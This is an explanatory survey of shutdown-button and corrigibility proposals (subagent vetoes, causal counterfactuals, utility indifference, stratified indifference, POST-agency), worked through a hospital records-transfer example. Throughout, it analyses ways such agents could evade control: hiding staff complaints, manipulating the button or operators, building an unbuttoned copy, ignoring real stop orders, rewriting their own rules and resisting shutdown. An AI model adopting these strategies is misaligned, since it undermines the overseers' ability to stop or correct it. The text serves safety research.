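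In the hospital example, suppose the default is to move no records, which is worth 0 in either case. The shutdown subagent vetoes Quick and Staged because they are worth −60 and −5 to it. Both subagents accept Small batches, which is worth 60 to the finishing subagent and 10 to the shutdown subagent. They could also agree on a lottery with a 2/3 chance of Staged and a 1/3 chance of Small batches, which is worth about 83 to the finishing subagent and exactly 0 to the shutdown subagent. If the old system were failing, so that doing nothing was worth −10, both would accept Staged.

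The outcome therefore depends heavily on the default. Wentworth and Lorell consider this the most important new problem their proposal creates. The default should do little harm, but the shutdown subagent must be able to improve on it. Otherwise, the subagent will veto every alternative.

Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the finishing subagent. A commenter doubted that a designer could arrange this, since either subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got an equal share. According to another comment, the AI as a whole may act as if a press had a definite probability, but this number would mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power, not the evidence. The subagents therefore negotiate the weight given to a press, which Taylor's designer chooses directly.

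If people can press the button at any time, the AI needs one subagent for each time the first press could come, and one for no press. A five-day transfer that people can stop once a day would need six. Tuesday's subagent supposes that nobody stops the transfer on Monday and that somebody does on Tuesday. It would object to Quick because the new system would still have no allergy records on Tuesday. Friday's subagent might not object, because nearly everything would have arrived by then.

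More subagents means more possible vetoes. If each of a hundred subagents had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a plan, the plan would fail 63 per cent of the time. One reply to this kind of objection is that subagents for neighbouring times have similar interests, so their vetoes would tend to coincide.

Another commenter worried that a subagent certain of a shutdown at the next step would veto investments. If an action costs 1 now and brings in 10 at every later step, that subagent counts only the cost. The reply was that U_S may assign the action a quite different value than U_N does. That is true, but the designer still has to write a U_S that doesn't lead the subagent to veto every useful expense.

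#### Bets with outsiders

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident in their claim that the AI won't manipulate the button. Neither subagent has a reason to manipulate it on its own, because each treats the button's state as having no cause. But they might gain a reason by betting with outside agents that predict the button in the ordinary way.

The supplier's contract shows how this could happen, even in Taylor's simpler design. It pays the agent if a stop comes without an order from the managers, so after signing it the agent would prefer that they not give one. Suppose we triple the contract's credit to 30 and its charge to 90. Block makes an order less likely, which raises the value of the contract under do(press) from 6 to 28.8. With a press weight of 0.2, that adds about 4.6 to the agent's score, more than the 3 that Block subtracts. So the agent hides the complaints, even though it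 still plans as if they had no effect on the button.

One suggested repair adds a subagent that uses the ordinary model of the world and doesn't care what the AI does, only about making money in the AI's internal betting. This should correct the AI's odds. The person who suggested it did not know whether it would also bring back a reason to influence the button.

The subagents do want an accurate reading of the button, since all their plans depend on it. A commenter pointed out that they might like to keep it in a vault, surrounded by sensors and away from people who might hide it or cut its wires. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI has no reason to keep the button working or its operators able to press it. It would not particularly care if it killed the operators as a side effect.

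### Supposing that people want to press

*Stop button*, a forum post subtitled "towards a causal solution", moves the intervention back a step, from the button to people's wish to press it. The AI maximises

B_s + V_f.

B is 1 if the button goes down and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, and V is the AI's original utility function. The subscript *s* means supposing that somebody tries to press the button, and *f* means supposing that nobody does. To score well on B_s, the AI has to leave people a button that works. For example, if it took over the managers' message channel to copy records faster, an order to stop would not get through, and B_s would fall.

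Moving the intervention also removes the AI's reason to change the server-room door code. When the AI supposes that the managers don't want to stop the transfer, it has no reason to expect them to cut the power. If U_S replaces B, with a press weight of 0.2, Staged scores 75 again, and changing the door code lowers the score to 72.

But B, as the post defines it, counts only whether the AI stops, not the state of the records. Quick and Staged both stop when told to, and Quick scores better on V_f, so the AI chooses Quick. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI shuts down on request while its drones go on to kill everyone, and the AI still scores high on both terms.

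The author calls this a lack of stability under delegation, and admits several other flaws. The AI might watch people obsessively for signs that they want to press the button, and press it for them once it was sure. It would want to keep people alive so that they could press it, possibly in conditions worse than death. The designer would also have to decide whose wish counts, since it is impractical to wait for all of humanity to agree that the AI should run. And the AI would not try to please people to avoid a shutdown, because it assumes that its behaviour has no effect on what they want.

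#### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, questioned the proposal at length in the comments. He first asked how the AI should treat a wish for shutdown that arises in the ordinary way. Suppose it does something alarming and people rush for the button. It might reason that their wish has an ordinary cause, so it is not the imposed wish in its utility function, and lock the doors. If it instead treated the wish as a reason to shut down, what would keep it from frightening people into wanting a shutdown whenever its prospects under V were poor?

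The author answered that the AI would learn its behaviour in two kinds of simulation, one where people come to want a shutdown whatever the AI does and one where they never want one. The AI would gain nothing by frightening people in either kind, and it would lose B by locking the doors in the first. If people already want to press the button, supposing that wish changes nothing, so the AI should respond to a real wish as it does to an imposed one.

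Soares replied that the AI would still have a reason to find out which kind of simulation it was in, and could do so by scaring people and watching whether they reached for the button. The author then proposed that people's wishes could change several times during a simulation, but never because of anything the AI did. Soares thought the AI would still have a reason to provoke people, to learn the answer sooner. The author thought the AI would learn more by keeping the button easy to reach, since people who wanted to press it would then do so. But the author accepted that some manipulation might help the AI learn faster.

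Soares also doubted that behaviour from these simulations would carry over to the real world, where people's wishes do depend on what an AI does. He argued that an intelligent system would notice that its simulated humans were the one exception to ordinary cause and effect, and might realise when the exception no longer held. The author conceded having underestimated this problem, but expected the AI to learn the exception and pointed out that it would shut down soon after anyone wanted it to. They did not resolve the disagreement.

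Soares also objected that the AI could build a copy of itself without a button, shut down to collect B, and leave the copy to pursue V. The author agreed that the utility function allowed this. Preventing it would require a separate measure of the AI's impact on the world, which was outside the proposal's scope.

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, a follow-up post by the same author, extended the idea to instructions other than "stop". The AI would earn reward for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, not for the outcomes themselves.

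Soares came to think that the proposal had the core of a good idea, because an AI that assumes it cannot affect people's wish to stop it sees no benefit in deceiving them about its aims. MIRI had studied a similar design in which the AI obeys the button but does not treat it as evidence of anything. In the forum version, the button does count as evidence, which gives the AI a reason to keep the button working. But the AI then has to act on a more fragile false assumption, that nothing it does can make people want to stop it. Soares suggested that someone could easily take the AI's money by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it starts to look frightening.

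## Keeping the plan responsive to warning signs

An agent with a fixed press weight does not interfere with the complaints, but it learns nothing from them. Suppose the hospital managers write on Monday morning, before the agent has moved any records, that they will probably call off the transfer. Their message is a *warning sign*, an observation that makes a press more likely, and it raises the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.9.

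| Plan | Expected value before the message (0.2) | Expected value after the message (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 68 | −44 |
| Staged | 75 | 5 |
| Small batches | 50 | 15 |

An agent with a press weight of 0.2 reads the message and stays with Staged, although Small batches is now 10 better. An ordinary planner responds by hiding the complaints. If Block still cuts the chance of a press to 0.01, Quick with Block remains worth 95.4.

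The hospital needs an agent that switches to Small batches and does nothing to change whether the stop comes. Several researchers looked for such a design in forum posts from about 2016. One participant hoped that somebody would find one or prove that none exists.

### Ignoring one channel of influence

Chris Olah suggested a way to let the press weight depend on what the agent will do, and Jessica Taylor helped formalise it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The agent takes an action, A, which leads to an outcome, C, with utility U(C). The action may also affect B, which then affects the outcome. In the hospital, B is whether anybody presses the button. The agent should choose the action with the highest utility, not counting any utility it gains by changing B.

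The method scores one distribution over actions, d′, against another, d. A distribution gives the probability that the agent takes each action.

1. Draw an action A from d, and see whether it leads to a press.
2. Draw a separate action A′ from d′.
3. Work out the utility of A′ with the button set from outside to the state that A led to.

In symbols, the score is

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

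A distribution d is a solution if no other distribution scores higher against d than d itself does. The agent's own behaviour determines the chance of a press, and with that chance held fixed, the agent could not do better by behaving differently.

A solution always exists if the agent can randomise. Each distribution d has a set of best replies, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one d belongs to its own set. The theorem applies because the mapping from distributions to best replies has a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of distributions and their best replies converges, the limiting reply is a best reply to the limiting distribution. A program that finds Nash equilibria could compute a solution.

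If the agent can't randomise, there may be no solution. Taylor and Olah's example is a game with four actions.

| Action | Does it lead to a press? | Utility if nobody presses | Utility if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

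If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so the agent would have done better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, so it would have done better to shut down. The solution is to choose each option half the time. Shutting down and making paperclips then each score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it, so the agent leaves the button alone.

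But the agent's real utility is zero, because it shuts down only when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips only when people are going to press it. The score of 5 comes from pairing each action with a button state that the other action produced.

The hospital's agent could end up randomising too. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.3 under Quick and 0.05 under the other plans. The agent prefers Quick when it takes the chance to be 0.05, and Staged when it takes it to be 0.3. The solution is for it to choose Quick with probability 2/15 and Staged otherwise, which makes the overall chance of a press 1/12, where the two plans tie. This is worth about 84.9 to the hospital on average, while Staged alone would be worth 90.

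### The ten-step game

Taylor and Olah also considered a game with ten steps. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for the rest of the game, press the button or destroy it. People press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, unless it has destroyed the button. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps the agent spends shut down if somebody does.

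The post proposed making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, which scores 5. Someone in the discussion below it found a better reply to that mixture: make eight paperclips, look at the button, and make two more if it is still up. This scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the proposed mixture is not a solution.

A commenter then worked out a mixture that is. Let p be the chance of a press after the eighth step. The two best strategies score:

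- shutting down at once: 10p
- making paperclips until somebody presses: 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p

They are equal when p is 5/9, and each then scores 50/9, or about 5.6. The next best strategy, making one paperclip and then shutting down, scores 49/9. Only the strategy of making paperclips leads to a press, so the agent has to use it 5/9 of the time and shut down at once the other 4/9.

The commenter put the real expected utility at only 10/9, which is also correct. When the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button and it has made no paperclips, so it gets 0. When it keeps making paperclips, people press the button after the eighth, and it gets 2 for spending the last two steps shut down. It keeps making paperclips with probability 5/9, so its expected utility is 5/9 × 2 = 10/9. An agent that made seven paperclips and stopped would get 7 without touching the button.

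### A coin that predicts the press

In both games, the agent's own behaviour causes the presses. In another example from the discussion, the agent did not cause the warning sign. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button goes down if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button goes down, a staple is worth 2 if it stays up, and any other outcome is worth nothing.

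Taylor and Olah's objective handles observations by comparing policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. It uses the overall probability of a button press under the agent's policy, which is one half here, and treats the button's state as independent of the coin.

| Policy | Score | Real expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always make a paperclip | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 1.25 | 2.5 |

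The agent therefore ignores the coin and always makes a paperclip. One participant thought this was right, since the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore that route. The reply was that designers want an agent to react to signs of a press without trying to influence the press, and that this objective prevents the agent from doing either.

The hospital's agent would make the same mistake. Suppose the managers send their message one time in eight, and the chance of a press is 0.9 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. The overall chance of a press is 0.2, so an agent that settles its policy in advance chooses Staged whether or not the managers send the message.

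### Tracking a default press probability

Armstrong suggested leaving only the current action out of the prediction, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. An ordinary planner weights each state of the button, b, by P(b | a, e), its probability given the action a and the evidence so far, e. Armstrong's agent uses P(b | e) instead:

Σ P(b | e) · E[U(C) | a, b, e].

The chance of a press still depends on what the agent will do, so we have to assume a standard course of action to calculate it. The chance of a press on that course is the *default press probability*. It can change with what the agent observes, but not with which action the agent chooses.

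Suppose the standard course is to carry out Staged and leave the complaints alone. The default press probability is 0.2 before the managers' message and 0.9 after it. Block is not part of the standard course, so it doesn't affect the weight.

| Plan after the message | Score without Block | Score with Block |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | −44 | −47 |
| Staged | 5 | 2 |
| Small batches | 15 | 12 |

This agent switches to Small batches and leaves the complaints alone, as the hospital wanted.

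The table uses do(press) and do(no press) because conditioning on the button's state, as Armstrong's formula does, lets the agent manage the news. A commenter on *Double indifference is better indifference* found the same problem in a version with fixed weights, and the remedy was again to use do().

#### Correcting the weights

Armstrong later found a way to avoid managing the news without supposing anything false about the button. In *The best value indifference method so far*, the agent keeps accurate beliefs and corrects the weights of its possible goals. Let q be the real chance of a press and w the weight of U_S. After each action,

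new w = new q + (old w − the new q that the agent expected, given its action).

If the action doesn't change the chance of a press on average, the bracket is zero and w follows the evidence, so the managers' message raises w from 0.2 to 0.9. If the agent then uses Block, the expected chance falls to 0.01, and the bracket adds back 0.89. If this would push a weight above 1 or below 0, the agent uses the closest possible weights that keep the average at 0.9. Even if nobody presses, w stays at about 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the complaints.

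Armstrong tested the method on a lottery that the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Two goals start with equal weight, and the agent arranges to receive the first goal only if it wins. If the weights were fixed at one half and the agent used ordinary conditioning, it would plan as if it had an even chance of winning. With the correction, losing leaves it with an almost equal mixture of the two goals, so it gains practically nothing from the arrangement.

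The drawback is that the agent doesn't always obey. *Translation counterfactual* gives an example in which a press is supposed to change the agent's goal. The chance of a press is one half until the agent does something that raises it to three quarters. To keep the weights equal, the agent has to ignore one press in three and keep its old goal. If careless work by the hospital's agent doubled the chance of a stop from 0.2 to 0.4, the agent would ignore half of the managers' stop orders.

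Armstrong acknowledges that the agent may not follow the goal people chose, but expects this to discourage it from influencing them, since it usually does better when people agree with its goal. That does little to help managers whose order the agent has just ignored. A designer could use the tracked probability only for planning and have the agent obey every press. But the agent would then have to plan with do(), and could again make the kind of bad bets that were a problem for Taylor's design with the die.

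### Choosing the default

The default press probability depends on the standard course of action, and a poor choice of that course can make the probability useless. A commenter on Armstrong's note imagined random action as the default. People would see no reason to stop an agent that acted at random, so the real agent would be confident that nobody would press the button and would not check whether anyone had.

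A default of doing nothing has the same fault. If the hospital's agent moved no records, no entries would go missing and nobody would complain. The default press probability might then be 0.01, and the agent would choose Quick. The managers' message might not raise that probability much, since a complaint about how the agent handles records is weak evidence of whether they would stop an idle agent.

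The default policy doesn't have to perform well. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert example, the robot asks whether a customer *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked identification. Actually following that policy would earn the robot −1 on average, but the answer to the hypothetical question still separates adults from teenagers, and the robot cannot change it by handing out more wristbands. Using this answer corrects the robot's behaviour just as effectively as the staff's random checks did.

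Armstrong proposed recalculating the default at every step, taking into account the agent's past actions and leaving out only the one it was considering. If Monday's work upset the nurses, Tuesday's default would be higher. Armstrong wondered what would happen if such an agent typed a message one bit at a time, treating the chance of a press as independent of each bit. After doing something that might lead to a press, it would start watching the button, but it might not have expected to.

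### A stake in later warnings

A commenter who otherwise liked this proposal replied that an early version of the agent might want to stop later versions from updating. Suppose the hospital's agent plans on Sunday with a default press probability of 0.2. It treats the button's state as a separate draw at those odds, whatever messages arrive on Monday. On Sunday, the agent would therefore see switching to Small batches after a message as a mistake that lowers the score from 75 to 50. If the message has a 1 in 8 chance of arriving, the expected loss is about 3.1.

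On Sunday, the agent would therefore accept a score up to 3.1 lower to keep itself from switching. It could commit itself to Staged, or set its mail program to delete anything from the managers. If the complaints are what would lead the managers to write, it could also use Block. Block lowers the score by 3, so Staged with Block scores 72, slightly more than the 71.9 the agent expects if it lets the message come. The agent ends up hiding the complaints after all, because it wants to keep a warning from its later self.

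*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar refusal to learn in experiments with a simulated robot. The robot has to ask a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor.

- Collecting money earns 10 under the banker's goal, and collecting a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's.
- Each move loses 0.1.
- Until the robot asks, it gives the two goals equal weight.

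When the robot knew that both parents would say "doctor", it went straight for the money without asking. This scored 4.9 by its own mixed standard and −0.1 by the doctor's. Another robot, which pursued whatever its mother *would* have said, went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

#### Manufacturing a warning

Armstrong's corrected weights don't give the agent a reason to avoid warnings. On Sunday, the hospital's agent expects to choose Small batches if the message comes, which is worth 15, and Staged if it doesn't, which is worth 85 at a press probability of 0.1. Its expected score is 76.25, compared with 75 for following Staged regardless, so it prefers to be able to receive the message.

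But the agent would still benefit from knowing early whether the button will be pressed, even if it finds out by deciding the outcome itself. Suppose that, with probability 0.2, it sends an alarming report that is certain to get the transfer stopped, and otherwise it hides every complaint so that nobody stops the transfer. Either action lowers its utility by 3. The agent now decides whether the transfer stops, instead of the managers, but the overall chance of a press is still 0.2, so the correction is zero. Because the agent knows the outcome in advance, it can choose Small batches before a stop and Quick otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 3 = 79.

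Armstrong and colleagues therefore distinguish an *unriggable* process, whose average result the agent cannot change, from an *uninfluenceable* one, which depends only on facts outside the agent's control. In their example, an agent is about to play chess, a coin toss decides its colour, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal to making the other side win. The goal is still equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

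An unriggable process can also become riggable when the agent learns more. If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, the robot cannot favour one career by choosing whom to ask. Once it learns that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* calls such processes unstable for this reason.

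### Whether the agent would keep the rule

An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove a rule it has a reason to avoid. Sunday's agent, for example, could change itself so that the default press probability stays at 0.2 forever. The commenter who raised this concern said the rule was not *reflectively stable*, meaning that an agent following it might choose to replace it. Taylor and Olah also could not find a stable rule that kept the agent in their ten-step game from making more paperclips after a press.

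Armstrong and O'Rourke studied the trade-off for an agent that is meant to maximise one reward, R, until a set time and another, R′, afterwards. They compensate the agent for the change but let it keep a fraction, ε, of what it expects to earn from R′.

- If ε is zero, the agent pursues R exactly as intended before the switch. But it would be equally happy to delete itself and hand over to a subagent that pursues R forever.
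- If ε is above zero, the agent prefers plans that help it pursue R′ later, as long as they are equally good for R. This makes the switch more stable, but it also distorts the earlier work. The agent would give up ε/2 of R, for example, to gain 1 of R′ later.

For any particular pair of rewards, a small enough ε leaves the earlier behaviour unchanged. But no single value works for every pair, so the designer would need to know something about the rewards in advance.

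The agent might also tamper with its predictions, because its compensation depends on how much value it expects to get under each goal. *Double indifference is better indifference* describes an agent that expects a change of goal and could gain by adopting a worse predictor, one that overestimates the value it would get under the old goal and underestimates the value under the new one. The agent would also need that predictor for later decisions, which limits how much it would distort it. The post proposes a further compensation term, calculated with the agent's current predictor, to remove the motive. The term is unnecessary if, roughly speaking, each predictor's estimates match the average it predicts for the next predictor's estimates.

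### Stratified indifference

Armstrong's *stratified indifference* tries to remove the motive to randomise as well. It sorts the possible situations by what people would have done if the agent had taken a default action. The agent then judges each situation by the goal people would have chosen, even if its real action leads them to choose another. For two goals, u and v, and a default action ∅, the score of an action a is

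P(u chosen | ∅) · E[u | a, in situations where ∅ leads to u] + P(v chosen | ∅) · E[v | a, in situations where ∅ leads to v].

Armstrong tests this with another lottery. People are equally likely to choose u or v, and the agent's ticket has a 0.1 chance of winning. If it wins, the agent can raise the chosen utility to 1. Otherwise u is worth 0 and v is worth 0.5. If the agent leaves the choice alone, it expects 0.1 when people choose u and 0.55 when they choose v, for an average of 0.325.

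The agent could instead make people choose u if and only if the ticket wins. This would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 with conditioning and equal weights, but it scores only 0.3 under stratified indifference. Situations in which people would have chosen u are still worth 0.1 on average, while those in which they would have chosen v fall from 0.55 to 0.5, because after a win the agent now raises u instead of v.

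In the hospital, the random number no longer helps because it gives no evidence of what the managers would have decided, but their message does. If the default is to carry out Staged, the message raises the weight of U_S to 0.9. The agent then chooses Small batches and does not interfere with the complaints.

The drawback is that this agent cares more about a hypothetical press than a real one. A commenter imagined that people are either patient, and would leave an idle AI running, or impatient, and would shut it down. An AI whose default is to do nothing would try to find out which they were. If it decided they were patient, it might ignore a real order to stop, because they gave that order in response to something the AI had done. If the hospital's agent chose Quick and the managers ordered a stop because the allergies were missing, the agent could ignore the order, reasoning that they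 would have let Staged continue.

Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limitation and recommend their version of the method only when people do not need to control the agent through the real event. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process people can change while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Stratified indifference is not reflectively stable either, although Armstrong thought compensation could make it stable.

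People may also have little say over an agent that stops when it predicts they would want it to. Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the person, whether or not the person asks it to. One of their examples meets this definition by working out what the person really wants and acting on that, even though it manipulates them and does the opposite of what they request.

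#### Recalculating from the present

A later method keeps the hypothetical decision but starts it from the present. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) studied parts of the world that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. At each step, the agent predicts how that part would develop if it took a default action now. It then scores every available action as if that part would develop as predicted.

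If the managers' decision is the protected part, then once they have given an order, the agent treats it as a fact, even if its own work provoked it. A button press also stays connected to its cause. In the possible situations where the managers have noticed missing allergies, they still press the button, so the agent has a reason to keep an untouched copy of the old data. Carey and Everitt place Taylor's design in the same family, although setting the button from outside breaks that connection.

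The method removes the agent's reason to steer the managers' decision, but the agent can still affect that decision by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that the protected part should be unlikely to come to harm unless somebody is trying to harm it. They don't know how to prove that this condition holds. The recalculation can also bring back Sunday's problem, because the agent's prediction of the managers' decision may change from one step to the next.

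Experiments can measure the quantities this method needs only for effects one step ahead. For later effects, the hospital would have to rely on a causal model of what its managers would have decided about a transfer that never took place.

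## Training an agent to have no preference about when it is stopped

The designs so far change either the payoff for a press or the probability the agent uses when it plans. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) changes the agent's preferences instead. The agent can accurately predict when people will stop it but has no preference about when they do.

A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

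1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

If the managers stop the transfer on Tuesday, an agent like this would rather leave the old system readable than locked. If they let the transfer finish, the agent would rather have complete records than gaps. But it has no preference between being stopped on Tuesday and finishing the transfer, however well or badly either goes.

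Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random, though not necessarily with equal odds. An agent could satisfy POST whether it wants only paperclips or wants to fill its user's bank account. Training an agent never to resist shutdown is harder, because it has to learn what people count as resistance, which includes staying on by manipulating the user but not staying on by pleasing the user. Thornley expects a simple condition to be easier to instil, and offers POST as a third line of defence in case both the agent's goals and its aversion to resisting shutdown turn out wrong.

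### Preferences with gaps

POST makes the agent's preferences incomplete, which Thornley illustrates with ice cream. On Monday, a customer with no preference between pistachio and mint picks one at random. On Tuesday, the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, and the customer still picks at random between that and pistachio. On Wednesday, the pistachio runs out, and the customer always takes mint choc chip over plain mint. No assignment of numbers to the flavours can describe these choices, because pistachio would have to be worth the same as both mint and mint choc chip, while mint choc chip is worth more than mint.

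The customer's gap between mint and pistachio is limited, since adding raisins to the mint might make them choose pistachio. Under POST, no improvement or worsening makes the agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another. This is how the proposal avoids Thornley's Second Theorem, which assumes complete preferences.

John Wentworth, who co-wrote the proposal for one subagent per possible press, has argued that the behaviour designers want already implies incomplete preferences. Let A be a good finished transfer, A− a slightly worse one, and B a stop. The agent should not give up anything to shift probability between A and B, or between A− and B, because that would influence the press. But it should give up at least a little to shift probability from A− to A, or it would be no use. Judged by these choices, the agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either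 of them, just as someone might prefer mint choc chip to mint but have no preference between pistachio and either of them.

But the gaps in the agent's preferences might not last. Suppose the agent can keep A or give it up for a later choice between A− and B. If it gives up A and then chooses at random, it may end up with A−, which is worse than the A it could have kept. It can avoid this by always choosing B over A−, but then it acts as if it preferred B. Enough choices of this kind could fill in the gaps and give the agent a preference about when it is stopped.

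Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, which avoids such losses without a lasting change in its preferences. He also argues that the dangerous gaps would remain. To fill one, the agent would first have to choose between a run sure to be short and one sure to be long, and later between uncertain mixtures of the two. It would therefore have to rule out a length and later consider it possible again, which an agent that updates its beliefs properly never does.

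### From gaps to neutrality

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between lengths need not pick at random whether to hide complaints, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths. Whether the agent hides every complaint or none, the managers might stop the transfer or let it continue. The two options are therefore *same-length lotteries*, meaning that they give some chance, however small, to exactly the same set of lengths.

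The argument that the agent will leave the complaints alone has four steps:

1. The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. If it has no preference between several outcomes, it won't pay to change their odds.
3. It therefore never pays to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Thornley calls this *neutrality*.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up something the agent could have spent on its goals, so a neutral agent doesn't resist.

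The first step extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences never form a circle. The following table shows why this assumption matters. It lists six lotteries, each paying an amount of money over a short or long run, depending on which of three equally likely states of the world is real.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
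| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

A gives the agent more than B in the first two states. In the third, their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between the two outcomes. If this were enough for the agent to prefer A to B, then by the same reasoning it would also prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. Thornley concludes that the agent has no preference between lotteries whose sets of lengths only partly overlap, such as A and B.

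For the second step, suppose the ice-cream shop gives away a cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours wouldn't pay the seller to bias the wheel. Thornley expects agents to learn the same habit in training. If a robot takes either of two identical cups of coffee at random, its user won't want it to spend money on getting the right-hand one.

More exactly, neutrality applies when one lottery is at least as good as another conditional on each possible length, and better conditional on at least one. The agent then always picks the better lottery, whatever the odds of each length. Thornley's example is an agent that makes paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown.

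| Option | Paperclips if stopped after one step | Paperclips if stopped after two steps | Chance of a second step | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows shutdown because resisting would leave the agent with one fewer paperclip for either length of time it might run.

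This extends weak indifference from two cases to any number of stopping times, so Thorstad's comparison with not paying taxes applies here too. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver who refuses to pay $10 for protection will probably have their windscreen smashed. Thornley replies that the driver would rather pay and keep the windscreen, while a neutral agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This answers the charge that the agent is confused about its own interests, but people may still lose a great deal from its choices.

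### Neutrality+ and preparing for a stop

Neutrality is enough to rule out Block, which costs 3 in both cases. It doesn't settle whether to prepare, because Quick is better if the transfer finishes and Staged is better if the managers stop it. It also doesn't settle whether to invest. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn either $1 now or $3 later. Taking the $1 is better if people stop the agent after one step, and waiting for the $3 is better if they stop it after two.

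Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. For each length, l, the agent has a utility function, u_l, and it picks lottery X over same-length lottery Y whenever

Σ u_l(X given l) > Σ u_l(Y given l),

where the sum runs over the possible lengths. An ordinary planner would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but an agent with Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out. It values earning now at 1 + 1 = 2 and investing at 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It values Allow at 4 and Resist at 2.

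#### Setting the weights

The sum is meaningful only if one unit of utility is the same size at every length. Thornley would fix the sizes during training. Trainers would make the agent indifferent between two lotteries, each of which improves the outcome at a different length. They would then check that adding a small bonus to either lottery makes the agent prefer it.

This scaling lets a designer decide how much the agent prepares for shutdown. Suppose trainers teach the hospital's agent to treat a gain of 1 in a finished transfer as equal to a gain of 4 in a stopped one. The agent then multiplies finished values by 4 before adding them to stopped values, so it ranks the plans exactly as it would with a press weight of 0.2.

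| Plan | Finished value × 4 | Stopped value | Sum | Sum divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 400 | −60 | 340 | 68 |
| Staged | 380 | −5 | 375 | 75 |
| Small batches | 240 | 10 | 250 | 50 |
| Staged with Block | 368 | −8 | 360 | 72 |

The agent chooses Staged and leaves the complaints alone. If the values were not scaled, it would weigh the two cases equally. If people can stop a transfer on any of five days, the designer could give each day its own weight, with more on the Wednesday when the managers meet.

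The same figures show how Thornley's proof works. An imaginary plan with scaled values of 375 if finished and −5 if stopped is slightly worse than Staged. Because the two scales match, the agent is indifferent between this plan and a second one that moves 30 units from the stopped case to the finished one, giving 405 and −35. The second plan beats Quick in both cases, so the agent prefers it to Quick. By transitivity, the agent prefers Staged to Quick.

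#### Accurate beliefs and fixed weights

The scores match those from Taylor's design with the die, but this agent doesn't assume that something outside the world is moving the button. It considers what a stop would normally mean, so it has a reason to keep an untouched copy of the old data. It would also reject the software supplier's contract, because it knows that nearly all stops follow an order.

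However, the weights don't change after training, so the agent keeps to Staged even after the managers' Monday message. The message can change the plan only by changing what the agent expects to achieve if the transfer is finished or stopped. Neutrality+ is therefore about as useful for preparation as the designer's guess at the press probability is accurate.

### The price of ignoring the odds

Suppose the hospital's agent could also move records at night, while the wards are quiet, without telling the nurses. This would add 1 to both of Staged's payoffs, but the nurses would find out in the morning, and the chance of a press would rise to 0.9.

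| Plan | Value if finished | Value if stopped | Real chance of a press | Agent's score | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 95 | −5 | 0.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Staged with night shift | 96 | −4 | 0.9 | 76 | 6 |

The agent runs the night shift. It doesn't try to provoke a press of the shutdown button, but it also gives no weight to having provoked one. The hospital loses 69 in expectation for a gain of 1.

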